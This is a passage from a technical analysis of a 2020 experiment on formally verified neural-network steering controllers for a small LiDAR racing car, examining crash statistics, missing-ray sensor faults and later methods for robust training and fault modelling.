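| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | not verified | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
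| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | not verified | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
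| All twelve | | 109 of 120 (91%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |

For the second TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer, the published table lists 5 safe runs in the uncovered hallway, but the 2019 preprint by Ivanov and colleagues lists 9. All the other driving results are the same in both versions. The researchers may have corrected a mistake or repeated the runs, or the 5 may be a misprint. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, which reused the recordings in 2023, also puts this controller at 90%, though it may have taken that figure from the preprint. If 9 is correct, the total for the uncovered hallway rises from 72 to 76 and all six TD3 controllers have the same score, but none of the comparisons below change.

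Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how safe a controller is. For 9 safe runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of safe runs is 55.5% to 99.7%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the controller would have a 2.5% chance of at least 9 safe runs, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of 9 or fewer. The interval for 5 safe runs is 19% to 81%, which overlaps most of the interval for 9. For no safe runs, it is 0% to 31%.

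The data are therefore enough to distinguish the worst controllers in the uncovered hallway from the best, but not to rank those in between. Even a controller that never crashed in the tests could still crash in almost a third of runs. To show at the same level of confidence that a controller crashes in fewer than 1% of runs, the researchers would have needed nearly 370 runs in a row without a crash.

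### Crashes that the proofs had ruled out

The proof guarantees that a verified controller never crashes in the model from any allowed starting position. On the real car, the verified controllers crashed 10 times in the covered hallway and 36 times in the uncovered one. Unless Verisig produced an incorrect proof, each of these 46 runs must have violated at least one of the proof's assumptions about the starting position, the dynamics or the observations. Ivanov and colleagues blame LiDAR faults, even for the crashes in the covered hallway.

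A real car may be unable to meet the condition on the starting position. The 2023 study, which proved a similar property for one of the same controllers, let the car's sideways position vary by 20 centimetres but fixed its heading at exactly zero and its distance from the far wall at exactly 9 metres. Nobody can place a real car that precisely, so if the 2020 proofs used the same starting set, strictly speaking they applied to none of the 240 runs. A controller that steers back towards the middle should correct a small heading error, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

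The real runs also had to meet an easier requirement than the modelled ones. The proof requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls, but on the real car only contact counted as a failure. A run in which the car passed 10 centimetres from a corner would have violated the proved property but still counted as safe. In the covered hallway, 90 of the verified controllers' 100 runs were safe, so the proved property held in at most 90 of them.

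The recordings contain LiDAR scans but not the car's true position, so nobody can directly count how many runs kept the full distance. The 2023 study estimated the positions in its 115 recordings from the scans, using the same bicycle and LiDAR models as the proof. These estimates are least reliable where reflections corrupt the scans, which is also where crashes are most likely.

A 10% failure rate is high for a controller with a safety proof. Each run contains only one right turn, so at that rate the car would complete a four-corner lap only about 66% of the time, if every corner were as difficult as the one in the test.

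### Was verification "strongly correlated" with safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from the runs in the covered hallway. They note that about 10% of these runs were unsafe and that the crashes were spread evenly across the controllers. They take this as evidence that the LiDAR formulas describe the real sensor well when no ray bounces away, and that verification is "strongly correlated" with safe driving.

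The verified controllers drove safely in 90 of 100 runs and the unverified ones in 19 of 20. These results count against a correlation between verification and safety, because if verification predicted safety, the crashes would be concentrated among the unverified controllers. Each of the twelve controllers crashed between zero and three times, which is about the variation to expect by chance if they all had the same crash rate of 9%.

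If each run is scored as safe or unsafe and each controller as verified or not, the correlation between the two is weak in both hallways. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is −0.06 in the covered hallway and 0.18 in the uncovered one, where verified controllers were safe in 64 of 100 runs and unverified ones in 8 of 20.

Even the 0.18 depends on just two unverified controllers. One was safe in eight of its ten uncovered runs, as many as any DDPG controller, and the other was safe in none. Of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve controllers, 13 have eight or fewer safe runs between them, so a pair picked at random would do at least this badly about one time in five.

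The experiment could hardly have found a strong correlation, because it included no controllers known to be unsafe in the model. Two controllers were unverified because the computation ran out of time, and they may never crash in the model from any allowed start. In that case, a perfect model would predict no difference between them and the other ten. A proper test would include controllers that crash in the simulator, to see whether they also crash more often in the hallway.

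The preprint, in which only seven of the twelve controllers had passed, shows how much the label "verified" depended on the computation. By its figures, those seven were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs and 47 of 70 uncovered ones, compared with 45 of 50 and 29 of 50 for the other five. By the time of publication, three of those five had moved to the verified group, although their driving results had not changed. (The researchers may have retrained some of the networks between the two versions, since the verification times for the larger TD3 controllers differ a great deal.)

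In a hallway much like the modelled one, the verified controllers drove the real car safely in about nine runs out of ten. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that the simulator they learned in was realistic enough for them to drive a real car. That is useful to know and was not certain in advance, but the researchers could have found it out without formally verifying the controllers.

Later papers by some of the same researchers emphasise the failures. Cleaveland and colleagues, who include Ivanov, cite the experiment as showing that controllers verified in simulation can still perform poorly in the real world. The 2023 study slightly overstates the results by saying that all twelve controllers had been verified and all crashed at least sometimes. Every controller did crash at least once in the uncovered hallway, but the published results list two of the proofs as unfinished. Both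 of those controllers are among the four that the 2023 study singles out as "pre-verified".

### Was a difficult proof a warning sign?

The width of the pieces might predict how safely a controller drives the real car better than whether it passed verification. A controller that needs narrow pieces probably reacts sharply to small changes in its input, and a missing ray is a large change. Time per piece would be a poorer measure of difficulty because it depends heavily on the size of the network.

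In the uncovered hallway, controllers verified with 0.5-centimetre pieces seem to have driven more safely than the others. They were safe in 52 of 70 runs (74%), compared with 12 of 30 (40%) for controllers that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces and 8 of 20 (40%) for unverified ones. There was no such pattern in the covered hallway, where the same three groups were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%), 26 of 30 (87%) and 19 of 20 (95%), respectively.

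The pattern disappears when the controllers are separated by training algorithm.

| Safe runs, uncovered hallway | 0.5 cm pieces | 0.2 cm pieces | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 50 of 60 | no controllers | no controllers | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| DDPG | 2 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 8 of 20 | 22 of 60 (37%) |

All six TD3 controllers passed with the wider pieces, so they can't be compared by how hard their proofs were. Among the DDPG controllers, the one with the easiest proof was safe in only two runs out of ten, worse than the average for the other DDPG controllers. The 74% is high because six of the seven controllers in that group were trained with TD3.

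The gap between the algorithms is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 924 ways to choose six of the twelve controllers, only eight give a group with 50 or more safe runs. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers covered the reflective surfaces, with TD3 controllers safe in 55 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 54. Network size made little difference in the uncovered hallway, where the smaller networks were safe in 37 of 60 runs and the larger ones in 35.

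The difficulty of a proof may still be related to safety. TD3 may produce smoother controllers, and smoothness may both make the proof easier and help the car cope with a faulty scan. If so, an engineer who didn't know how a network had been trained could treat a difficult proof as a warning. Ivanov and colleagues similarly take a need for narrow pieces as a sign that a network is less robust. Their two examples are the first DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer and the second with 128. These are the two whose simulated paths varied so much with the starting position, and both did badly in the uncovered hallway.

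Three of the other four DDPG controllers contradict this explanation. The second with 64 neurons per layer was easy to verify but crashed in eight of ten runs. The first with 128 needed narrow pieces, and the third with 64 never passed verification, yet each was safe in eight runs. Six controllers are too few to show whether the explanation is right. Researchers could test it by training several dozen controllers with the same algorithm, recording how narrow the pieces had to be for each, and driving all of them past the same reflective surfaces.

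### One car and one hallway

All 240 runs used the same car, LiDAR unit and walls. More runs would have given a more precise crash rate for that hallway, but would not have shown how often the car would crash in other buildings. The 60% for the uncovered hallway depends on where its reflective surfaces were, and the 91% depends on how many of them the researchers covered. The figure could be much lower in a building with a glass door at the corner, or higher in one with matt walls throughout.

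The paper also doesn't report the order of the runs or how the researchers chose the starting positions. If they drove all ten runs of one controller in a row, a change in the car or the hallway could have affected only that controller. For example, a draining battery would gradually slow the car at constant throttle, and a cover that came loose would cause extra reflections in the next few runs. Mixing the controllers in random order would have prevented such effects from looking like differences between networks.

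### What later robot tests add

Researchers have since found the same problem on other machines. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained controllers for a pole on a cart and for a quadrotor in stages, each with a larger set of starting states than the last. A controller passed a stage only if a statistical test in simulation showed, with 99% confidence, that it would break the safety limits or fall short of the required performance in at most 1% of random scenarios.

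Controllers that had passed only the first stage could still fail outside that simulation. One failed to balance the pole on the cart, and both quadrotor controllers failed to complete their course in a more detailed simulator. The controllers from the final stage worked on the physical cart and quadrotor, even with a large fan blowing at them. Their verified sets of starting states were 6 times as large as the initial set for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified set is a practical measure of whether a controller is ready for real use.

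The size of the set, like the width of the pieces in the racing-car study, measures the margin by which a controller passes, and it has a similar weakness as evidence. The final-stage controllers had also trained for longer and on more varied starts, which alone could explain their success. The type of training clearly mattered too, because a first-stage controller trained with random noise did balance the pole. Curcio and colleagues put only verified or mathematically certified controllers on the hardware, so their tests can't show how much worse an unverified one would have been.

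Verification has a better record when researchers use it to reject controllers. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) describes a search for navigation policies that might collide or drive in endless loops, and tests on a real robot confirmed that the policies rejected by the search were flawed. Verisig could not reject a racing-car controller this way, because an unfinished proof contains no example of a crash. Discarding the two unverified controllers would have removed one that crashed in all ten uncovered runs, but also one that was safe in 18 of its 20 runs overall.

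## Which LiDAR faults make a verified controller crash?

Missing LiDAR rays are the best-documented cause of these crashes. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five of the 21 rays around the turn in simulation, four controllers with completed proofs crashed in 17% to 76% of runs. The proofs rule out crashes in the same model when the sensor is intact. Ordinary measurement noise seems to cause fewer crashes, even when it affects every ray.

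### How a nearby wall disappears

A LiDAR measures how long a laser pulse takes to reach a surface and return, so it needs some of the light to come back. Painted walls, wood and cloth scatter light in all directions and return an echo at almost any angle. Glass and mirrors send most of a slanted beam away from the sensor. According to *Mapping with Reflection* (2019), the echo from glass is strongest when the beam strikes almost head-on and weakens quickly as the beam slants, until the sensor can't detect it.

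When the F1/10 car is in the middle of the hallway, a ray pointing 57.5 degrees to the right of its heading should meet the wall after 0.89 metres. If a metal panel deflects the ray and no echo returns, the controller receives a reading of 5 metres, the same as for open space. Rays pointing further forward hit the panel at a slant, so they are more likely to be lost than rays pointing straight sideways, which hit it almost head-on and may still return an echo. The controller relies on the more forward rays to detect the next turn.

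Sometimes the deflected beam hits a matt wall and enough light returns by the same route for the sensor to measure the longer path. In the example, the beam would cross to the opposite wall and the sensor would read 2.67 metres, as if there were a wall behind the panel. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) uses such double reflections to locate mirror-like surfaces that an ordinary LiDAR may miss.

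Dark surfaces can also make rays go missing because they absorb light. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) measured how much light was reflected by white and black plastic tubes, which often serve as track walls for F1TENTH cars. The white tube reflected up to 9.5% of a red test laser's power, and the black one between 0.3% and 4.7%, depending on the light's polarisation.

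| Sensor | Maximum range, white tube | Maximum range, black tube | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 10 m | 3 m | under 5 cm up to 8.5 m on white; similarly low on black within its range |
| Radar | 7 m | 7.5 m | 10 to 15 cm on white; under 10 cm on black beyond 2.5 m |
| Depth camera | 6 m | 6 m | grows with distance, to 61 cm at 6 m on white |

On the black tube, the LiDAR was accurate up to 3 metres and returned nothing beyond that. This had little effect on driving. On an oval track with one black half and one white half, a car using only LiDAR averaged 7.729 seconds a lap. Adding a depth camera cut the average by 0.04 seconds, and adding radar made the car about 4% slower.

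Those walls were matt, however, and the LiDAR could still detect them from nearby. The car also estimated its position and planned a path, whereas the 2020 controllers steer directly from the scan. In the 2020 hallway, matt black walls would mainly make the car detect the end of the hallway from 3 metres away instead of 5. A shiny panel is worse because it can hide a wall less than a metre away.

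### Removing five rays in simulation

Ivanov and colleagues found groups of missing rays in scans that had led to real crashes. To test whether the missing rays could explain the crashes, they returned to the simulator and removed five randomly chosen rays around the turn.

| Controller | Safe runs, simulation with five missing rays | Safe runs, real uncovered hallway | Safe runs, real covered hallway |
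|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The controllers rank in nearly the same order by safety in simulation as in the uncovered hallway. Overall, 58% of runs were safe in simulation and 55% on the real car. Each controller had only ten real runs, so any of the four differences between simulation and the real car could be due to chance.

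Only the rays had changed in the simulator, so missing rays are enough to make these controllers crash. They may not have caused every crash in the hallway, where the car's motion and timing also differed from the model. The agreement between the simulated and real results is also limited evidence, because the researchers copied the fault pattern from a real crash and already knew how each controller had driven. The second DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer would have been a harder test, since it was easy to verify but drove badly in the uncovered hallway.

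### Why place and timing matter

Losing five LiDAR rays can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which five are lost. A missing ray reads as 5 metres. On a long straight, the central ray already reads 5 metres, so losing it changes nothing. The rays on either side of it should read 3.76 metres, so losing one adds 1.24 metres to its reading. A ray pointing almost straight sideways should read about 0.75 metres, so losing it adds more than 4 metres.

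The direction of the missing rays also determines what the fault looks like in the scan. A right turn appears as a group of long readings on the right. If rays go missing on that side before the corner, the scan resembles a turn that the car hasn't reached yet. If the missing rays point at the wall ahead, the hallway seems to continue and the car may turn too late.

On a straight, the car has room to recover. If a fault makes the controller steer fully right for two decisions at top speed, and it then steers back equally hard, the car ends up 14 centimetres off its line. After four wrong decisions, it would be 53 centimetres off and less than 30 centimetres from the wall. The controller makes about four decisions while the car passes a one-metre panel at top speed.

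The car has less room at the corner. If it starts the full-steering turn from the middle of the hallway two decisions too early and doesn't correct the mistake, it hits the inside corner. The same two mistakes ten metres earlier would have reduced its clearance by 14 centimetres. A count of missing rays averaged over a whole run would not distinguish these cases.

It also matters whether the same rays stay missing from one scan to the next. If a different five disappear every tenth of a second, some of the steering errors cancel out, whereas a fixed panel can cause errors in the same direction for several decisions. Ivanov and colleagues don't report which case they simulated.

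### Benign and adversarial noise

A proof that covers missing rays needs a model of when they occur. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues divide sensor errors into two kinds by how hard they are to learn. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the real and clean scans when the car is in state x.

Noise is benign if Δ changes slowly as the state changes. Formally, for every distance ε, there must be a bound on how much Δ can differ between two states at most ε apart. Even large noise can be benign, for example when a LiDAR always reads 20 centimetres too long or a change in lighting affects every camera image alike.

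Noise is adversarial if, in some set of states, Δ differs from its value elsewhere by more than a fixed amount. The error then jumps when the car moves slightly across the edge of that set. A panel that deflects a ray only at certain angles has this effect. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a neural network, but the noise need not come from an attacker.

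Both definitions need some repair. The first excludes almost nothing, because readings are capped at 5 metres and so their error is always bounded, even when rays are missing. A stricter version would require the change in Δ between two states to approach zero as the distance between them does. The second, as printed, compares states in the set with all states, including themselves, but a state's noise can't differ from itself. The researchers presumably meant to compare them only with states outside the set.

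A neural network that generates LiDAR scans is a continuous function, so it smooths out the jump in distance when a ray goes missing, as it would at a corner. If the reading jumps from 0.9 to 5 metres, the network also produces readings in between, such as 2, 3 and 4 metres, that the sensor never returned. The verifier would have to prove the car safe for all of them. Training can make the transition steeper, but that takes a larger network.

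### Learning which rays go missing

Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a network that makes a yes-or-no decision for each ray. The exact LiDAR formulas first compute a clean scan from the car's position and heading. The classifier takes the scan, position and heading and predicts which rays will be missing. The program sets those rays to 5 metres and leaves the rest unchanged, so a reading can jump directly between its clean value and 5 metres.

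The training data came from the 115 recordings of the real car, roughly ten per controller, with the positions estimated from the scans. The researchers labelled a ray as missing if its reading differed from the formula's prediction by more than a threshold. This label covers any large error, including a reading that is too short, which the model wrongly turns into open space. Missing rays were rarer, so mistakes on them counted four times as much in training.

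| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Scans with every ray classified correctly | Error in steering commands (no unit given) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 61% | 3,700 |
| 4 × 100 | 77% | 2,312 |
| 5 × 100 | 87% | 1,485 |
| 6 × 100 | 98% | 774 |
| 6 × 200 | 100% | 594 |

The researchers counted a scan as correct only if every ray was classified correctly, because a single wrong ray can change the steering considerably. If mistakes were independent, 87% accuracy on whole scans would correspond to over 99% accuracy on individual rays. Even with the largest classifier, some steering error remains, because knowing which rays are missing doesn't give the exact reading of every ray. For the controller the researchers examined most closely, the average error was small, but in some scans it reached the full 30 degrees between hard left and hard right.

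The researchers trained and measured accuracy on the same 115 recordings, so the 100% may partly reflect memorisation. In place of a separate test set, they simulated each controller with the fault model and compared its crashes with the real ones. They argue that this works much like a test set because the simulated car passes through somewhat different positions. However, the simulation still uses the same hallway with the same shiny surfaces, and the recordings end partway down the second hallway, beyond which the model is unreliable.

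| Controller | Safe runs, real car | Safe runs, simulation with the 5 × 100 classifier | Range across all five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | 80% | 88% | 82% to 97% |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 90% | 92% | 74% to 92% |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 90% (50% in the 2020 publication) | 98% | 78% to 98% |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | 0% | 29% | 27% to 32% |

Waite and colleagues consider these rates very close. The fault model separates the worst controller from the other three, but it makes that controller look safer than it was. If its true rate of safe runs were 29%, the chance of ten crashes in a row would be only about 3%.

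The study's appendix covers the other eight controllers, and its simulated results include a larger error. The second DDPG controller with 128 neurons per layer was safe in 40% of real runs but in 84% to 89% of simulated ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. For this controller, removing five random rays gave a much closer estimate, 51%, without any training.

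Larger classifiers also did no better at predicting crashes. Across all twelve controllers, the average gap between the simulated and real crash rates was 14 or 15 percentage points for every classifier size, although whole-scan accuracy rose with size from 61% to 100%. Part of the gap is due to having only ten real runs per controller. But if the larger networks had learned more about where rays go missing, and not just the details of particular recordings, the gap should have narrowed. A fairer test would train on the runs of eleven controllers and predict the crashes of the twelfth.

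### Range noise, weather and complete failure

Lin and colleagues made the closest comparison between missing rays and range noise, using simulations of one of the 2020 DDPG controllers. They removed three or five rays in some runs and added a random error of up to 0.9 or 1 metre to the readings in others. They mention that crashes were less common with the noise, but don't give the rates.

In the middle of a straight hallway, three randomly chosen missing rays add an average of 10.6 metres to the scan in total, and noise of up to 1 metre on all 21 rays adds about 10.5, so the total size of the error doesn't explain why their effects differ. Noise probably does less harm because it lengthens the readings on both sides of the car about equally and changes with every scan, so its effects on the steering tend to cancel.

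A test on a real F1TENTH car supports this. In *End-to-end Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2023), the real sensor's noise differed from the simulator's, and the car steered less steadily but still got around the track safely most of the time.

Fog, rain and snow are more likely to remove distant LiDAR readings than near ones. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) models the chance that a point at distance d survives as e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. If half the points at 5 metres disappear, only about 10% of those at 0.75 metres do. This should affect the 2020 controllers less than a shiny panel does, because replacing a distant reading with 5 metres changes it little. Nobody seems to have tested these controllers in such weather.

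Droplets can also return echoes, which look like obstacles close to the car. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, tested false short readings on a simulated F1TENTH car that had to overtake a slower one. They set some forward rays to 10 centimetres and also added noise, delays and dropped scans. A planner that checked possible paths against the scan rejected many of them as blocked. As the false readings became more frequent, it mostly ran out of time or came too close to an obstacle. The 2020 controllers can't slow down, so a false obstacle would probably make them swerve.

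Their test also delayed each scan by 200 milliseconds. At top speed, the 2020 car travels 48 centimetres in that time, slightly more than the 45 centimetres by which it can be late in starting its full-steering turn.

In cars that use LiDAR differently, other faults can be worse than missing points. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated faults in Baidu Apollo, self-driving software that combines LiDAR with cameras. For each fault, they searched for settings that would cause a safety violation in 100 traffic scenarios.

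| LiDAR fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Noise from faulty circuits | 51 |
| Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Strong light | 65.7 |
| Rain, snow or dirt on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Sensor moved out of position | 90.6 |
| Sensor tilted | 95 |

These figures come from a search for the worst version of each fault, and the violations include running a red light, blocking traffic and failing to arrive, so they can't be read as crash rates. Noise that is benign in Waite and colleagues' sense is easy to model, but it can still be dangerous. A tilted sensor's error is close to benign because the tilt distorts every scan in a similar way, yet this fault caused the most violations.

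If the 2020 car's LiDAR failed completely and every ray read 5 metres, the network would keep receiving the same input and giving the same steering command until the car hit something. Research on complete LiDAR failure mostly measures how well software still detects objects. *MambaFusion* (2026), for instance, kept 79.7% of its detection score using cameras alone, but that figure doesn't measure whether a car would stay on the road.

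A complete sensor failure is easier to notice. At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, a driverless car lost its motion-sensor data for 400 milliseconds and its position estimate went wrong. The software detected the fault, stopped using that estimate and brought the car safely to a halt (*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, 2025). A missing LiDAR ray is harder to detect because it reads as 5 metres, which is also a normal reading. A check of the LiDAR's hardware would not find the fault either. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classes echoes lost to absorbent surfaces as environmental faults, which occur even when the sensor is working as designed.

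## Can a controller be made to withstand missing rays?

In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues reproduced missing rays in their simulator but could not train a controller that coped with them. They used random starting positions and added random noise to the measurements, two standard precautions for moving from simulation to reality. They give no figures for their training attempts and don't say whether they also removed rays during training. Researchers have since worked on better training methods, a second network that repairs the scan, blending two planners, and monitors that warn of a crash. No published study appears to have shown that any of these protects a real car from missing rays.

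### Why small noise is poor preparation

Ivanov and colleagues blame the size of the jump between a normal reading and a missing one. On the ray 57.5 degrees to the right, a lost echo can change the reading from 0.89 metres to 5. Typical simulated noise has a standard deviation of about 5 centimetres, so this jump of 4.11 metres is about 82 standard deviations. Training with that noise never includes a jump this large, so it doesn't determine how the network will steer when one occurs.

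Missing rays can affect a neuron far more than noise does. Suppose a neuron in the first layer gives all 21 rays the same weight w. Independent noise of 5 centimetres on every ray partly cancels out and typically shifts the neuron's sum by 0.05 × √21 × w, or 0.23w. Losing five neighbouring rays on the right shifts it by about 20.8w, or 90 times as much. A shift that large can push the neuron to the flat end of its tanh curve, where its output is almost the same whatever the other sixteen rays read.

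Developers still usually prepare controllers for imperfect sensors by adding small amounts of noise during training. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a RoboRacer controller that learns in a simulator with Gaussian noise added to the LiDAR, speed and turning rate, then drives the real car without further training. Robustness tests often use the same kind of noise. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) tests driving policies in 500 Waymo traffic scenarios at each of several levels of Gaussian LiDAR noise. As the noise grew, policies with an added safety-prediction component kept their violations low, while the others committed more. These results are useful evidence of how the policies handle inaccurate readings, but they provide little evidence of how the policies would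 handle missing rays.

### Training against the worst case

A more demanding approach is to train the controller against an adversary that corrupts what it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the theory. For the racing car, the objective would be

max_π min_ν E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with steering δ_k = π(ν(y_k)) and ν(y) in B(y).

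Here y is the true scan, π is the controller, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The adversary ν replaces each scan with another from a permitted set B(y). It can't move the car or the walls, so a crash happens only if the controller reacts badly to the false scan.

Solving this problem directly is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to ordinary training. For DDPG, the penalty is proportional to

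Σ_y max |π(y) − π(ŷ)|, where the maximum is over all ŷ in B(y).

The penalty is large if some permitted change to a scan would change the steering a lot. Its justification is a theorem that limits how much reward the adversary can take away, given how much it can change the controller's actions. The limit is very loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, its multiplier is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward for a single step, so the theorem explains why the penalty should help but gives no usable safety guarantee.

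They tested the method on simulated robots, letting the adversary change each observed quantity by a limited amount. The table gives the rewards for the median of eleven trained controllers. Reacher's rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

| Task | Ordinary DDPG, no attack | Ordinary DDPG, attacked | Trained on attacked observations, attacked | Trained with the penalty, no attack | Trained with the penalty, attacked |
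|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 31 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 41 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 39 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −27.9 | −25.8 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Walker | 1,870 | 790 | 837 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

Attacking the network during half of its training steps barely helped or made it worse. This result may be relevant to the failure in 2020. The penalty helped in all five tasks. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), replaces the penalty with a second learner that acts as the adversary, and alternates between training the network and training the adversary.

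For missing rays, B(y) would have to contain every scan in which up to five of the 21 readings become 5 metres. There are 27,896 of these, few enough for a computer to try them all on a network this small. But missing rays on the right can look like a right turn, and the penalty would then require the controller to ignore that pattern, so it couldn't respond properly to a real turn. Zhang and colleagues keep B(y) to neighbouring observations partly because an unlimited adversary makes the problem trivial. They also prove that in some problems, no controller that looks only at the current observation is best in every state.

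### Training with sensors switched off

Random sensor dropout replaces the adversary with chance. During training, the simulator removes some readings at random, and the controller maximises its average reward over all the patterns:

max_π E_m[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with δ_k = π(m_k(y_k)),

where m_k sets a random selection of the rays to 5 metres. The controller can accept a bad result for a rare pattern if this improves the average, so the method is less likely than worst-case training to produce an overcautious controller. For the same reason, it offers no protection against the one pattern that a particular glass door produces every time.

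In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) report the most recent results on a robot with its LiDAR disabled. Their simulated robot, which had two cameras and a 32-ray LiDAR, had to reach a goal among 20 obstacles. They trained two networks with random camera and LiDAR dropout, and two others, one of them wired like a fruit fly's brain, with every sensor always available. They ran 500 trials for each combination of network and sensors.

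| Network | Dropout in training | Success with all sensors | Success without LiDAR | Success without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | yes | 85.2% | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| MobileNet | yes | 86.6% | 83.8% | 56.6% |
| Fly-brain network | no | 96.6% | 83.8% | 64.6% |
| Artificially wired network | no | 88.8% | 71.4% | 53.0% |

Without LiDAR, the dropout-trained networks lost between 1 and 3 percentage points, and the others lost 13 and 17. But the fly-brain network, one of the others, still did as well without LiDAR as the dropout-trained networks. It lost more because it had made better use of the LiDAR, whereas the dropout-trained networks may have learned mainly to ignore the sensor. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of dropout, because the four designs differ in many other ways and each was trained only once.

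A robot with cameras can ignore the LiDAR rays and rely on its cameras, but the 2020 car had only LiDAR, so it could not.

The order of training examples might matter too. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs each clean scan with a corrupted copy, sometimes with points removed, and trains an object detector on the least affected scans first. The aim is for it to learn stable shapes before it meets the difficult cases. A steering network could follow the same schedule, but unlike a detector, which only has to find objects in one scan, it must also handle the effects of its earlier errors.

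### Memory of earlier scans

Ivanov and colleagues suggested that convolutional or recurrent networks might solve the problem by adding a predictive element. A recurrent network carries information from one scan to the next. If a wall was 0.89 metres away a tenth of a second ago and the car has since moved 24 centimetres, a reading of 5 metres is suspicious.

A sudden jump in a ray's reading isn't proof of a fault, because real corners cause jumps too. When the same ray passes the inside corner, its reading goes from 0.89 to 3.68 metres. Neighbouring rays can help the network distinguish this from a faulty jump to 5 metres. At a real right turn, the rays further forward clear the corner first. If a ray at 57.5 degrees reads 5 metres while its neighbour at 46 degrees still hits the right wall, the gap can't be a corner of this track, so a single scan is enough to detect the fault. If the forward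 rays are missing too, the network would need information about the wall from earlier scans.

Recent controllers often use a short memory. *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding three past observations significantly improved the training results of a robot that drives between rows of plants. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) gave the controller of a real one-tenth-scale car the last three observations, each containing 18 LiDAR distances, the speed and the turning rate. On the 2020 car, three scans would span 0.2 seconds. That car takes about 0.4 seconds to pass a one-metre panel, so every scan in its memory could contain the fault before it reached the end of the panel.

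Honda and colleagues also needed no fault model, because they trained on the real car and so included any faults its sensor produced on the track. The car drove, crashed, reversed away from the wall under a separate controller and carried on, for up to 900 training episodes. The trained car averaged 2 metres per second on a slippery course, compared with 1.36 for one trained with the usual treatment of crashes. However, they didn't test missing rays, and they trained each controller only once. Learning by crashing is also practical only for a small car on an enclosed track.

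Giving the controller memory would make the proof harder. A controller that reads three scans has 63 distances as input, and the verifier would have to track the 42 older ones at each step, along with the car's position, speed and heading. With a recurrent network, the verifier would have to track the network's internal state instead of the older distances.

### A denoiser in front of the controller

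In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite and colleagues corrected the controller's input instead of changing the controller. They placed a denoiser, a small network with one layer of 100 neurons, between the LiDAR and one of the 2020 controllers. From the 21 faulty distances, it estimates the 21 that a perfect sensor would have measured. They trained it on real scans, each paired with the clean scan that the LiDAR formulas give for the car's estimated position.

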